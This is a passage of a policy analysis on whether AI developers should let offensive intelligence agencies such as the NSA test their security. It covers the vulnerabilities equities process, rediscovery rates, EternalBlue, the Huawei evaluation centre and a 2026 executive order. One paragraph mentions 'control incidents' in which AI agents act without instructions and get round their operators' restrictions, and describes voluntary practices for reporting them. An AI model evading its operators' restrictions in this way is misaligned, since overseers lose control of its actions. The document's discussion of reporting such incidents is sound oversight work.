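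Nobody seems to have measured this effect, and the reasoning behind it has limits. Ablon and Bogart thought that overlap between two rival groups with secret stocks might be higher than in their data, because such groups may want similar flaws and use similar techniques. But they also thought it might be lower, because exploit developers who already have a few flaws in a product seldom look for more, so two groups could each stop after finding different ones. One team told them that outsiders found its flaws less than once a year.

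The testers may also have had help that a foreign service would lack. If the developer gave them a map of its network and told them which virtualisation software it used, they could spend all their time on that product. A foreign service might never learn that it was worth examining. This advantage should be weakest in a test where the team starts with no more information than an outsider could get.

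To justify keeping the flaw secret, an agency would have to argue that foreign services probably could not find it, even though its own staff just had. That might be true of a flaw that took exceptional skill to find, but the agency would need to explain why this one did.

The test itself may also make rediscovery more likely. Ablon and Bogart learned from experienced exploit developers that a hint of a flaw in a particular piece of code can be enough to find it. If the NSA advised the AI developer to stop relying on virtual machines, without explaining why, everyone who heard the advice would have such a hint, as would anyone who stole the developer's emails.

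### A simple test for retention

Under the comparison introduced earlier, disclosure is worthwhile when *p* × *q* × *H* is greater than *V*. The rediscovery formula supplies *p*, the chance that a hostile service gets the flaw while it still matters. The harm *H* has two parts: *b*, the chance that a service with the flaw manages to break in and copy the weights, and *L*, the loss if it does. Retaining the flaw therefore makes sense only if

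*V* > [1 − (1 − *r*)^*t*] × *q* × *b* × *L*.

Suppose the NSA wants to keep the virtualisation flaw for two years. All of the following numbers except the rediscovery rate are invented:

- the yearly rediscovery rate *r* is 13 percent, which gives 24 percent over two years;
- the chance *q* of a fix in time is 80 percent;
- the chance *b* of a successful break-in is 5 percent;
- the loss *L* from stolen weights is $10 billion;
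- the intelligence *V* from the foreign data centres is worth $60 million.

Multiplying the first four gives an expected loss of about $97 million from keeping the flaw secret. That is more than $60 million, so the government should disclose it. With RAND's rediscovery rate of 5.8 percent, the expected loss would be only $45 million, and the government should keep the flaw secret. On these numbers, the recommendation changes at a rediscovery rate of about 8 percent a year, so it depends on which study the government uses.

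That is partly a result of setting *b* at 5 percent. The next table keeps the other invented numbers and changes only *b*.

| Chance that a service with the flaw copies the weights | Yearly rediscovery rate above which disclosure is better |
|---|---|
| 1% | 50% |
| 5% | 8% |
| 20% | 2% |

If the chance of a break-in is 20 percent or more, the government should disclose the flaw under any of the published rates for large samples, but if it is 1 percent or less, none of those rates is high enough to justify disclosure. The disagreement between the two studies matters only between those values, so officials might do better to argue about *b*. A security test provides unusually good evidence about *b* because the team has shown that the flaw can be used to reach the weights. But a foreign service would still have to get a program running inside one of the virtual machines and avoid detection,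 so the test does not show that *b* is close to 100 percent.

A partial warning appeals to an agency because it can reduce the expected loss in this calculation. If the warning leads the developer to move its weights to physically separate servers, *b* might fall to half a percent, and the expected loss to about $10 million. Ablon and Bogart's advice to defenders supports such a move, because they thought isolation had to be physical, which ruled out virtual machines. But *L* here includes only one developer's weights, so the government would have to add the possible losses of everyone else who used the software.

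Nobody can put reliable figures on most of these quantities. *V* is secret, *L* is a guess about how a foreign government would use a stolen model, and *r* should count only hostile finders. The formula is mainly useful for showing which assumption an official is relying on. Ablon and Bogart describe a stricter position, that any chance of an adversary finding a flaw can justify disclosure if the consequences are severe enough. In the formula, this means treating *L* as so large that the other numbers hardly matter.

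### Why a later update cannot undo the theft

One common compromise is to keep a flaw, watch for signs that somebody else is using it, and disclose it if any appear. This limits the damage from ordinary espionage. If a foreign service has been reading a company's email through the flaw, a software update stops it from reading later messages.

A thief needs to get in only once to steal a model's weights, and can then run the copy on its own computers, where no update from the vendor or the developer will reach it. The developer can't disable stolen weights the way it can change a stolen password. The stolen model will lose value as better models overtake it, but the thief will still have its abilities.

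The VEP's rule that agencies must promptly reconsider a retained flaw once attackers exploit it therefore offers little protection, because by then the weights may already have been stolen. Agencies may also have little warning, because the exploit developers in the RAND study needed a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit, and AI may shorten this. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that Mythos could turn flaws into the building blocks of an exploit and combine these into a complete attack. A foreign service with a similar model could find the virtualisation flaw, build the exploit and copy the weights between two of the board's monthly meetings.

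## Whether offensive agencies have passed on the flaws they found

An AI developer deciding whether to let an offensive agency test its security would want to know what the agency did with the flaws it found in the past. Britain's examination of equipment from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei is the only well-documented programme that resembles a security test of a company. In the other known cases, the agencies found flaws through their own research, without an invitation from the products' makers.

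### EternalBlue

The most damaging known case began with a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files between computers. The NSA built an exploit for it called EternalBlue, which could take over a computer across a network without the user doing anything. emptywheel's *The EternalBlue Source Might Have Been Able to “Fish DOD with Dynamite”* quotes two former employees who spoke to the Washington Post. One called the resulting intelligence "unreal", and the other said using the tool "was like fishing with dynamite".

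The Post's anonymous sources said the NSA used EternalBlue for more than five years before telling Microsoft about the flaw, which would put the first use in early 2012 or before. The NSA has not published its own dates. Officials knew the flaw was dangerous and debated telling Microsoft, but kept using the tool in the meantime, according to The Next Web's *NSA knew about the vulnerability exploited by NotPetya for over 5 years* (2017). The US military was also running vulnerable versions of Windows when the NSA began using the tool, as emptywheel pointed out.

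If those dates are right, the NSA first decided to keep the flaw when, according to Michael Daniel, it was reviewing flaws without involving other agencies. It is not public whether the Equities Review Board ever considered the flaw.

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA hacking tools. The agency kept its EternalBlue exploit secret until it learned that thieves had taken it, and then warned Microsoft, according to the Daily Herald's *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*. Microsoft released an update in March 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published the exploit a month later.

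Security experts told Fortune (2017) that the NSA had disclosed the flaw responsibly. Techdirt's *NSA Was Concerned About Power Of Windows Exploit* (2017) concluded that the agency had turned to the equities process only when it could no longer prevent a leak. Both accounts can be true, because the NSA did the right thing once it knew about the theft, but nothing public suggests that it would have told Microsoft that year if it hadn't known.

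In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware used a modified version of EternalBlue to lock computers in more than 150 countries, including hospital computers, according to International Business Times' *WannaCry Ransomware Attack*. Criminals had already used the exploit in April to make other people's computers mine a cryptocurrency. NotPetya, which destroyed data at companies around the world, followed in June. It also spread using passwords it collected from infected computers, so the Windows update alone would not have stopped it.

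All these attacks came after Microsoft issued the update, so they succeeded partly because victims were slow to install it. But an update in 2012 would have given them five years to install it before WannaCry instead of two months. Microsoft criticised the NSA for keeping the flaw secret for so long.

The earlier calculation allowed for rediscovery but not for theft. The NSA built the EternalBlue exploit and failed to protect it, and it was later used in WannaCry, which Western governments blamed on North Korea, and NotPetya, which they blamed on Russia. The chance *p* that a hostile service gets a retained flaw should therefore include the chance of a leak, which would make disclosure the better choice in more cases.

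### Flaws the agencies chose to report

In January 2020 the NSA reported a Windows flaw and, for the first time, let Microsoft publicly credit the agency with the find. The flaw, catalogued as CVE-2020-0601, was in the code that checks digital certificates. It could have been very useful to an intelligence agency, because an attacker could use it to make malicious software look as if a trusted company had signed it, or to impersonate a secure website. The NSA published its own advisory urging organisations to install Microsoft's update, and officials said the agency had taken credit to build trust.

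This is good evidence that the NSA sometimes gives up a valuable flaw without being forced to by a leak. It is weaker evidence about how quickly the agency does so, because neither the NSA's advisory nor Microsoft's notice gave the date the flaw was found. The agency also chose which case to publicise, and would naturally have chosen one that reflected well on it.

GCHQ has a longer public record of reporting flaws. By 2016, vendors including Apple had credited its information security arm with finding flaws. In May 2019, Microsoft credited GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) with reporting BlueKeep, a flaw in the Windows feature for controlling a computer remotely. Like the flaw EternalBlue exploited, BlueKeep could have let an attack spread from machine to machine without users doing anything. Microsoft thought it serious enough to issue updates even for Windows XP, which it had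 stopped supporting years before.

GCHQ and the NCSC (2018) described a "proud history" of disclosing weaknesses when they published the British equities process, but admitted that they keep some secret. According to ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community*, Ian Levy, then the NCSC's technical director, said they might do so to meet an intelligence need or because disclosure could leave a product's users less secure.

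Inspectors from the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), the watchdog for British surveillance, have also examined how GCHQ makes these decisions. They visited the agency twice in 2019 and watched one meeting of its Equity Board. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019* found evidence of "careful, evidence-based decisions" about individual flaws. But the inspectors questioned how far GCHQ considered the combined risk of all the flaws it kept, and wanted closer oversight by ministers.

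The inspectors' account is stronger evidence than anything public about the NSA, because they saw the process from inside and had no stake in keeping flaws secret. Still, they described their visits as initial and published no count of flaws disclosed or retained. They visited at the invitation of GCHQ's director, and IPCO's *The Equities Process* notes that the oversight gained a legal basis only in December 2022.

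### The Huawei evaluation centre

Huawei supplied equipment to Britain's main telecoms operators, and the government worried about relying on a Chinese company for national infrastructure. In November 2010, under an agreement with the government, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire. The centre's staff, who numbered 39 at the end of 2019, examined the source code and equipment that Huawei supplied to British networks.

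The staff worked for Huawei, but GCHQ, and later the NCSC within it, had a great deal of control. It sponsored their security clearances, which were at the level required for members of the intelligence services. The centre's director until 2015 was a former senior manager at GCHQ. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* reproduces terms of reference under which GCHQ directed the centre's research into tools and techniques, led senior appointments and made the final decision if board members disagreed. The NCSC's chief executive chaired the board, with a Huawei executive as deputy.

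In 2013 a parliamentary committee recommended that GCHQ directly employ the staff of Huawei's evaluation centre. The National Security Adviser, Kim Darroch, rejected this in the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013). He thought Huawei employees would find it easier to get the company's code and talk to its engineers. The non-disclosure agreements between Huawei and its hundreds of suppliers would also have been an obstacle for GCHQ staff. An AI developer that invited government testers to examine software it had bought could face the same obstacle.

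#### What the centre found

The board never published an exact number of flaws. The table draws on four of its reports, the last of which is the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021). A product evaluation examined one product in isolation, and a solution evaluation examined equipment as an operator had set it up.

| Year | Product evaluations | Solution evaluations completed | What the board reported about flaws |
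|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 27 | 3 | "A significant number" |
| 2018 | 39 | 3 | "Several hundred vulnerabilities and issues" |
| 2019 | 42 | 4 | Significantly more than in 2018 |
| 2020 | 24 | 5 | No total, but Huawei had fixed all those the centre reported |

The Shape of Code's *The 2019 Huawei cyber security evaluation report* (2019), a sceptical blog post, called the 2018 figure meaningless because it could cover one minor flaw and several hundred spelling mistakes. The post was right that the HCSEC Oversight Board gave no breakdown by severity, but calling the figure meaningless was unfair. The board wrote that many of the flaws were of high impact, and listed types such as cryptographic weaknesses and default passwords. It also compared the total with earlier years and found it broadly in line with the larger number of evaluations. The post usefully suggested counting how many of the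 flaws the centre found had also been reported by other people, which would have provided a rediscovery rate for flaws found by testers.

#### Whom the centre told, and in what order

From 2012 the centre reported each flaw simultaneously to the NCSC or its predecessor, the affected operators and Huawei's headquarters, which was responsible for fixing it. This is close to what a full-disclosure agreement would require. In the example of the virtualisation flaw, the AI developer is in the operators' position, because it depends on another company's product, and the vendor is in Huawei's. Under the Huawei arrangement, both would have learned of the flaw at the same time.

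Some independent evidence supports this account. Huawei's representatives sat on the board, which approved its reports unanimously, so the company could have objected if it had not been receiving the findings. The accountants Ernst & Young also audited the centre every year. In 2019 they found three reports that had gone to Huawei before the NCSC or the operators. All three concerned flaws that the centre had rated low in impact, and the centre changed its system to stop this happening again.

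In 2015 GCHQ accidentally let an encryption key expire, and for about four and a half months the centre could not send its evaluation reports to the agency's security arm. The centre kept sending them to operators, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board, and told GCHQ directly about significant flaws. Operators evidently did not have to wait for GCHQ to read and approve a report.

However, Ernst & Young did not check whether the centre was independent of GCHQ. Its audits covered only independence from Huawei, because the government feared that the company would hide its flaws. An AI developer worried about the testers' ties to an intelligence agency would need an audit of their independence from that agency.

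#### The exception in 2019

The centre could delay giving Huawei the full details of a flaw if its impact was "of national significance", so that Britain could first assess and reduce the danger. The board wrote that this was rare but had happened in 2019. David Paul reported on the news site DIGIT that the centre had withheld the flaw from Huawei and not reported it, but the board described only a delay in releasing full details.

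The board did not identify the flaw or say how long the delay lasted. The most likely candidate is a set of critical flaws the centre found that year in Huawei's fixed-line access equipment. British operators had to take what the board called "extraordinary action" to reduce the risk. Huawei then fixed the flaws but introduced another major problem while doing so.

A defensive motive for the delay is plausible, because telling Huawei might have alerted the Chinese state before British networks were safe. The stated purpose was to let the British side protect itself, whereas an agency that wanted to exploit the flaw quietly would have had reason to keep it from the operators as well. But Huawei's equipment was in use in 140 countries by 2013. Any foreign operators with the same flaw would have had to wait too, and the NCSC's parent agency spies on foreign communications. Huawei usually received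 findings at once, but the arrangement allowed an exception for the most serious ones, which are also the most useful to an intelligence service.

An AI developer might accept a similar exception if it favoured the developer. The testers could tell the developer about the flaw first, let it move its weights, and then tell the vendor. The developer would have more reason to object if the exception let the agency tell nobody.

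#### Whether an equities review applied

The annual reports for 2019 and 2020 do not mention an equities review of the centre's findings. According to IPCO, the British process deals with flaws that analysts may identify while "working at GCHQ or elsewhere within government". The centre's staff worked for Huawei, so the process may not have covered their findings. Usually there would also have been nothing to decide, because the company responsible for the fix already knew about the flaw. The delay in 2019 did require a decision, but the board did not explain who made it or what criteria they used.

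The reporting rule also did not cover flaws that GCHQ might have found in Huawei's equipment by itself, and the terms of reference did not require the agency to give these to the centre. GCHQ could have supervised an honest examination in Banbury while its intelligence staff kept their own list of Huawei flaws. The rule did not mention the companies that made components for Huawei's products either. If the centre had found a flaw in a component, Huawei would apparently have had to pass it on to the maker.

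The Huawei centre is encouraging in one respect, because testers supervised by an offensive agency reported hundreds of flaws a year to Huawei, normally without delay. But Huawei, which the government distrusted, paid for the testing, and the testers examined its products in a laboratory rather than trying to break into its internal network. Many of the flaws also resulted from basic mistakes. The record contains little about what the agency would have done with a rare and subtle flaw in a product that its own targets used.

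### Reasons for suspicion

In 2014 the New York Times and Der Spiegel reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had broken into servers at Huawei's headquarters in China. The agency wanted to learn about Huawei's links with the Chinese military and to find ways of spying through equipment the company sold to other countries. The published reports on the Banbury centre contain no evidence that its findings helped the NSA or GCHQ do this. But GCHQ, which supervised the centre, routinely shared intelligence with the NSA, its closest partner, and a flaw in Huawei's equipment would have been valuable to the NSA.

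Security advice has also come under suspicion. In 2006 the US standards agency, NIST, approved Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating the random numbers on which encryption depends, with the NSA's help. The method used two fixed numbers. In 2007 two Microsoft cryptographers showed that whoever chose these numbers could know a secret relationship between them and use it to predict later output from a small sample. In 2013 press reports based on Snowden's documents suggested that the NSA had deliberately weakened the standard. The NSA has never confirmed doing so, though it is strongly suspected. NIST advised people to stop using the method after the reports. This case does not concern testing either, but a tester usually recommends repairs as well as reporting flaws, and a developer would have to consider whose interests the recommendations served.

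### How many flaws the agencies keep

These cases might be exceptions, so researchers and officials have tried to estimate how many flaws agencies keep overall. Jason Healey concluded in 2016 that the US government probably held dozens of zero-days, not the hundreds or thousands many people imagined, and that by then it was adding fewer than ten a year. He had to rely on official statements and limited leaked information.

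Healey's two figures are compatible. The size of a steady stock is roughly the number of flaws added each year multiplied by the average number of years they last. Ablon and Bogart estimated that the flaws they studied lasted 6.9 years on average. At that rate, an agency that kept five new flaws a year would hold about 35 at a time, and one that kept nine would hold about 62. This does not show that either figure is right, since both could be wrong in the same direction.

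Even a stock of 35 flaws would carry a considerable combined risk, which is what the British inspectors were asking about. If discoveries are independent and outsiders find each flaw at RAND's lower rediscovery rate of 5.8 percent a year, there is about an 88 percent chance that they find at least one of the 35 within a year (1 − 0.942³⁵). Officials who consider each flaw separately could overlook this combined risk.

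Keith Alexander, a former NSA director, put the share of flaws the agency discloses at about 90 percent, according to the Daily Herald. In 2015 the NSA put it at more than 91 percent, but counted only flaws that had been through its internal review and were in products made or used in the United States. The other 9 percent included some that vendors had fixed before the NSA told them, so the share it deliberately kept may have been smaller.

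These claims could well be accurate. If the agency kept five flaws a year and these made up 9 percent of the total, it would have disclosed about 50 a year, the same order of magnitude as the 39 that the whole government disclosed in fiscal 2023. But neither percentage reflects how long a flaw was kept before disclosure, so an official could count the flaw behind EternalBlue as disclosed, even after more than five years of use.

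Outsiders learn about the flaws an agency has found mainly when the agency discloses them or somebody leaks them. Public credits show only the disclosures that the agency was willing to be credited for. Microsoft's March 2017 update, for example, did not name the NSA as the finder. Leaks show only flaws that the agency kept secret, and the Shadow Brokers chose which of those to publish. A flaw that an agency uses for ten years and abandons when the vendor rewrites the product would leave no public trace.

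Finding more cases would not produce a reliable disclosure rate, because nobody knows how the missing cases differ from the known ones. The Huawei centre partly avoids this problem, since Huawei could see what it received and the auditors could examine the centre's reports. But Huawei could not have known about a flaw that the testers or GCHQ had left out.

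## Whether access for testing could serve the agency's own intelligence work

An offensive agency that reported every flaw it found could still gain from a test. Its staff would return to an agency that gathers foreign intelligence after working with an unreleased model or moving around inside a company's network. None of the public accounts described below shows an agency collecting intelligence through access granted for a test. This is limited reassurance, because an agency would classify such use and the developer might never notice it. The accounts do show that the NSA now deals with AI developers in several capacities and wants their models for more than evaluation.

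### The NSA's roles since June 2026

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave the NSA much of its present role. The order directs the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to build a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests of how well AI models can hack. The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, has only a consulting role. A model whose hacking ability passes a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials, but the wording is unclear about whether this means setting the threshold or applying it to particular models. The Federation of American Scientists, in *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, took it to mean both, and objected that one official would set the standard and judge who meets it "with no outside validation".

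The order provides no appeal. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* quoted Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label."

If a model is labelled as covered, the government asks its developer for voluntary access to it for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to "other trusted partners". The developer may also help officials choose those partners. An earlier draft proposed 90 days, but Trump rejected it hours before he was due to sign it. His adviser David Sacks said the shorter period would let companies take part without delaying their releases. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

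Access is supposed to come with "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, nondisclosure and use. Most of these would stop the model or its secrets from leaking out of government. Only the requirement on "use" could limit what officials themselves do with the model, and the order doesn't define the term. The order doesn't ban intelligence work during the 30 days or require the government to delete anything afterwards.

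Two clauses at the end of the order weaken these protections further, although both are standard in executive orders. One preserves agencies' existing legal authority, which would include the NSA's authority to collect foreign intelligence. The other prevents anyone from enforcing the order in court, so a developer that wanted a binding limit on use would need a contract.

The White House finalised its voluntary testing framework on 3 August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*), and the framework may spell out limits on how the agency can use its access. But officials did not disclose the document, the metrics or the starting date at the time (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*), and the text was still secret on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains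 hidden*). Developers may therefore know of restrictions that the public can't assess.

The order also set up the clearinghouse for software flaws, which the administration later named Gold Eagle. The Treasury leads it, and it is meant to coordinate repairs and keep participants' scans from conflicting. The order doesn't limit what an agency may do with a flaw while the vendor is working on the update. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested fiscal year 2027 funding for the clearinghouse.

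Three days after the order, the directive NSPM-11 instructed the national security agencies to acquire the best models for their own staff. It called for making the models "broadly available to national security professionals", as quoted by the Congressional Research Service, and for using several suppliers to avoid depending on one. The same directive contains the plan for joint red-team exercises with developers. The NSA was therefore assessing frontier models, helping to protect them and trying to acquire them at the same time.

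Testing and intelligence work are hard to separate in practice. In August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted "access to all the models" while describing talks with developers about the voluntary tests. The ExecutiveGov article *Tim Kosiba* presented the same talks as a way to acquire leading AI technology faster. Kosiba did not name the companies or confirm that any had given the NSA an unreleased model. He promised that people would check the agency's use of AI for "complete compliance with the law", but that promise does not address lawful uses that a developer might object to.

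In October the NSA gained another channel for information from AI developers. Its AI Security Center, by then called the Super Intelligence Security Center, joined NIST and CISA in publishing ten voluntary practices for "control incidents", in which AI agents act without instructions and get around their operators' restrictions. Under the practices, developers should share details of these incidents and of near misses with both the NSA's centre and NIST's, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

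### What each kind of test would provide

An intelligence agency might want at least four things from a frontier developer. A model evaluation and a security test would provide different ones.

| What the agency might want | From a model evaluation | From a security test |
|---|---|---|
| The model as a hacking tool | Yes, while access lasts | Only if the testers copy the weights |
| Users' data | No, because evaluators write their own questions | Possibly, if the testers reach stored conversations |
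| Knowledge of the developer's systems | Some, from questions about how the model works | Yes, unavoidably |
| Early sight of unpatched flaws that models find | Yes, if evaluators run the model on real software | Possibly, if the testers reach the developer's own list of findings |

### The model as a hacking tool

To measure how well a model can hack, evaluators need a version that attempts the tasks they set. The version sold to customers may refuse them, which is why CAISI often receives models with reduced safeguards. An agency that conducts offensive cyber operations would want the same version for that work. Whether it could use the model unnoticed would depend on where the model ran. If the model stayed on the developer's servers, the developer could record each request. If it ran on a classified government network, the developer would not see the requests unless the agreement entitled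 it to the logs.

Axios reported on 19 April, before the order existed, that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a powerful hacking model. It was unclear what the agency was using it for, though most other organisations with access were using it to scan their own systems for flaws.

In June the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive operations, and that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers inside the agency to help adapt it. The newspaper cited unnamed "people familiar with the arrangement", according to Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*. The sources did not know whether the engineers were assisting live operations or only customising the model. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* gives the same account and adds that Mythos could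 be used to break into networks in China or Iran. Both articles rely on the Financial Times report, and neither describes a particular operation.

If the report is right, it is good evidence that the NSA wants frontier models for attack, but poor evidence that it would misuse a test to get them, since Anthropic's engineers could hardly have been there without the company's consent. The timing should still interest other developers. Within about two months of Anthropic sharing Mythos Preview with selected organisations to find and fix flaws, the NSA was reportedly using Mythos for attack. It isn't public whether both uses relied on the same agreement.

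The NSA's counterparts in Britain have Mythos through an evaluator, the AI Security Institute. They may use it only for defence, but this is the clearest public example of access given to an evaluator also reaching an intelligence agency.

People fear two kinds of misuse that no one has documented. An agency might use an evaluation copy against a real target during the 30 days, or keep using it afterwards. A security team that reached the weights might also keep a copy, which would give the agency permanent use of the model without the developer's monitoring. The order's undefined requirement on "use" and any terms in the developer's own contract limit both. Anthropic's public dispute with the Defense Department would not settle the matter either, because the company insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but not foreign espionage.

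### Users' data

Foreign officials, engineers and executives enter draft documents, computer code and questions into AI services. Their conversations could reveal what they are working on and what they don't know. Evaluating a model doesn't require access to these conversations, but a team testing the developer's security might come across them while trying to reach the model's weights, for example by taking over an administrator's account that can open customer records.

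Large stores of text are also becoming easier to exploit. *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency's cybersecurity chief expects AI to do some tasks "much faster" than the days or weeks they now take. People whose messages were among millions of others once had some protection because there were too few analysts to read them all, and that protection is shrinking.

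American law restricts this interest more than the other three. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) generally requires a court order before the government can target Americans, or anyone inside the United States, for electronic surveillance. Executive Order 12333, the main presidential order on intelligence, requires agencies to follow rules approved by the attorney general when they handle information about Americans. The Stored Communications Act also stops companies that serve the public from voluntarily giving the government their customers' messages, with some exceptions. One exception lets a company protect its own property, and a developer's lawyers might rely on it to give testers access to customer data. That exception would be much harder to apply if an agency kept the messages for intelligence.

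Foreigners abroad have far less protection. Section 702 of FISA, a temporary power that Congress has to keep renewing, lets the government compel American service providers to hand over these foreigners' communications without a separate warrant for each person. The act defines providers broadly, probably including companies that offer chatbots. If so, the NSA would have little reason to secretly take data from a test when it could demand the same data by law.

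An agency with a legal right to demand some of a company's data may still want another way to get more, as an episode from 2013 shows. The NSA was already obtaining data from Google and Yahoo under section 702 when the Washington Post reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA and GCHQ were also tapping the private links between the two companies' data centres outside the United States. The NSA denied that it collected data abroad to get around legal limits at home. Neither company had invited the agencies in, so the episode is not an example of an agency abusing a test.

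### Knowledge of the developer's systems

A security test necessarily shows the testers how the network is built and defended, and even a review of the model alone could reveal a good deal. The Congressional Research Service warned that participating companies might face "more probing questions about model architecture, training data, and red-teaming results". Reports of control incidents would also describe how a developer's restrictions had failed.

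An agency could use what it learned from testing to get back into the developer's network. But an agency that is not ordinarily allowed to target American companies would be more likely to use it to break into foreign ones. AI developers in different countries face similar engineering problems and run some of the same software, so an NSA team that had spent a month finding its way to an American company's model weights would have a better idea of where to look in a Chinese company's network.

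A sketch in the documents leaked in 2013 shows how such details help. It marked the point where Google's servers removed the encryption from users' traffic, beyond which the data travelled unprotected between data centres. Anyone with the sketch knew where a tap would produce readable messages. There is no suggestion that the agencies learned this from a security test, but testers would learn this kind of detail.

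The legal limits mostly concern disclosure. The executive order calls for protection of confidentiality and intellectual property, and the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's secrets without legal authority. A tester who briefed the NSA's own hackers might not break either rule, because the information would stay inside the agency. The federal law against computer hacking might not protect the developer either, since it exempts lawfully authorised intelligence activity. A developer incorporated in the United States counts as a U.S. person, so the NSA faces restrictions on targeting it. A French or Canadian developer that invited the agency to test its security would not normally have that protection.

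Someone might also steal what the NSA learned. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers. After the theft of EternalBlue, a developer could reasonably worry about this even if it trusted the testers' intentions.

### Early sight of unpatched flaws

Testing whether a model can find unknown flaws may require running it on real software, and a successful run finds a flaw in somebody's product. The NSA could therefore learn of flaws that the vendors don't know about. It could avoid this by testing models only on old software with known flaws, but the benchmark is classified, so outsiders can't tell which method it uses.

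Anthropic has used Mythos to compile a list of thousands of suspected flaws in other people's software, which vendors need time to fix. A security tester who reached that list would see far more flaws than the dozens that Jason Healey thought the US government held in 2016, though many would be of little use to a spy.

Bloomberg News reported on 30 April that the NSA was using Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft's software, according to Digital Today. The agency was comparing Mythos with its other tools and was impressed by its speed, Curry wrote. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg did not say which flaws Mythos had found or whether the NSA already knew about them. The work may have been purely defensive, because the networks the agency protects almost certainly run Microsoft products. Microsoft said it was also using Mythos on its own software, so it might soon have found any flaws that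 the NSA found first.

However, vendors can't repair everything at once. ProPublica described the danger of leaving minor flaws for later when a model like Mythos can combine several into one serious attack. It quoted Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA who now advises Anthropic: "You can chain four low-level flaws, and that can equal a high severity." A list of flaws that vendors know about but have not yet fixed would therefore be useful to an attacker, even if none of them looked dangerous on its own.

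The VEP doesn't cover flaws on such a list, because the vendors already know about them. The NSA could keep using the virtualisation flaw in the earlier example after the software's maker had heard about it, until the foreign data centres installed the update. The VEP would not require anyone to review that decision. Nor would it require a review if an agency learned of flaws through Gold Eagle and used them while vendors were still repairing them.

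Using a flaw during this period doesn't by itself delay the repair, so it does less harm than keeping the flaw secret from the vendor. But Gold Eagle is also supposed to prioritise repairs. An agency that helps set those priorities could argue for repairing a useful flaw later, and could probably find a plausible reason. Nothing public suggests that the NSA has done this. The order's requirements on use apply to access to models and don't mention flaws in the clearinghouse, so companies that contribute findings would have to set their own conditions.

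### Whether the NSA needs a test to get these things

People who favour NSA testing can reply that an agency with a large budget doesn't need to misuse a test, because it can buy what it wants. Some evidence supports this. US Cyber Command is building systems that let its staff switch between models from different developers, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). Brigadier General Reid Novotny, its chief AI officer, said these might even include "an open-source made-in-China model". More than 100 cybersecurity specialists told the government in June that Anthropic's Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". If comparable models are available, secretly reusing one company's test copy would gain the agency little and risk a scandal.

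That reply is persuasive about the model but much less so about the other information that testing could expose, because a contract for an AI service does not include other customers' conversations, a map of the developer's network or its list of unpatched flaws.

An agency can also lose access that it gets by contract. In June, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits, according to DiMolfetta (2026). An agency in that position would have more reason to value any access it still had through testing, though there is no evidence that the NSA acted on this.

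U.S. law restricts the targeting of Americans, which should reassure a developer about its American users and, to a large extent, about itself. But the law does not prevent the NSA from using an American company's model, or a flaw found with that model, against a foreign ministry. This is the use an intelligence agency would be most likely to want, and a developer with customers around the world might object to it.

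### Whether a developer can refuse

A developer worried that testing could serve the agency's intelligence work can decline to take part, because the executive order makes early access voluntary. The Congressional Research Service says major developers might decline, which it treats as one of the scheme's possible gaps. But refusing the government can have consequences, as Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows, although its refusal had nothing to do with a test.

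In January, Anthropic and the Defense Department were negotiating a $200 million contract. The department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes", but the company insisted on its two exclusions. Axios reported that in February the department moved to cut Anthropic off and to make the department's vendors do the same. In early March the administration designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Tom's Hardware described the step as unprecedented against an American company and said it put Anthropic in the same category as Huawei. Anthropic sued, claiming the designation violated the First Amendment. By June two courts had issued contradictory rulings.

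The administration then put pressure on Anthropic outside procurement. Ten days after Trump signed the executive order, it directed the company to prevent foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both for all customers to comply, according to an Associated Press report in the Winnipeg Free Press. The company thought the government's concern about a potential security issue did not warrant this. The executive order had stated that it did not require a license to release models, but the directive still led Anthropic to withdraw two.

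Anthropic's treatment does not show that a developer would suffer the same for turning away the NSA's testers. The contract dispute concerned how the military could use Claude, and the administration gave national security as its reason for the June directive. Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos finds vulnerabilities in classified US govt systems* (2026) described the designation as retaliation, while some defence officials told Axios that Anthropic's stance proved the military could not rely on the company. None of these accounts mentions a company that suffered for refusing a security test.

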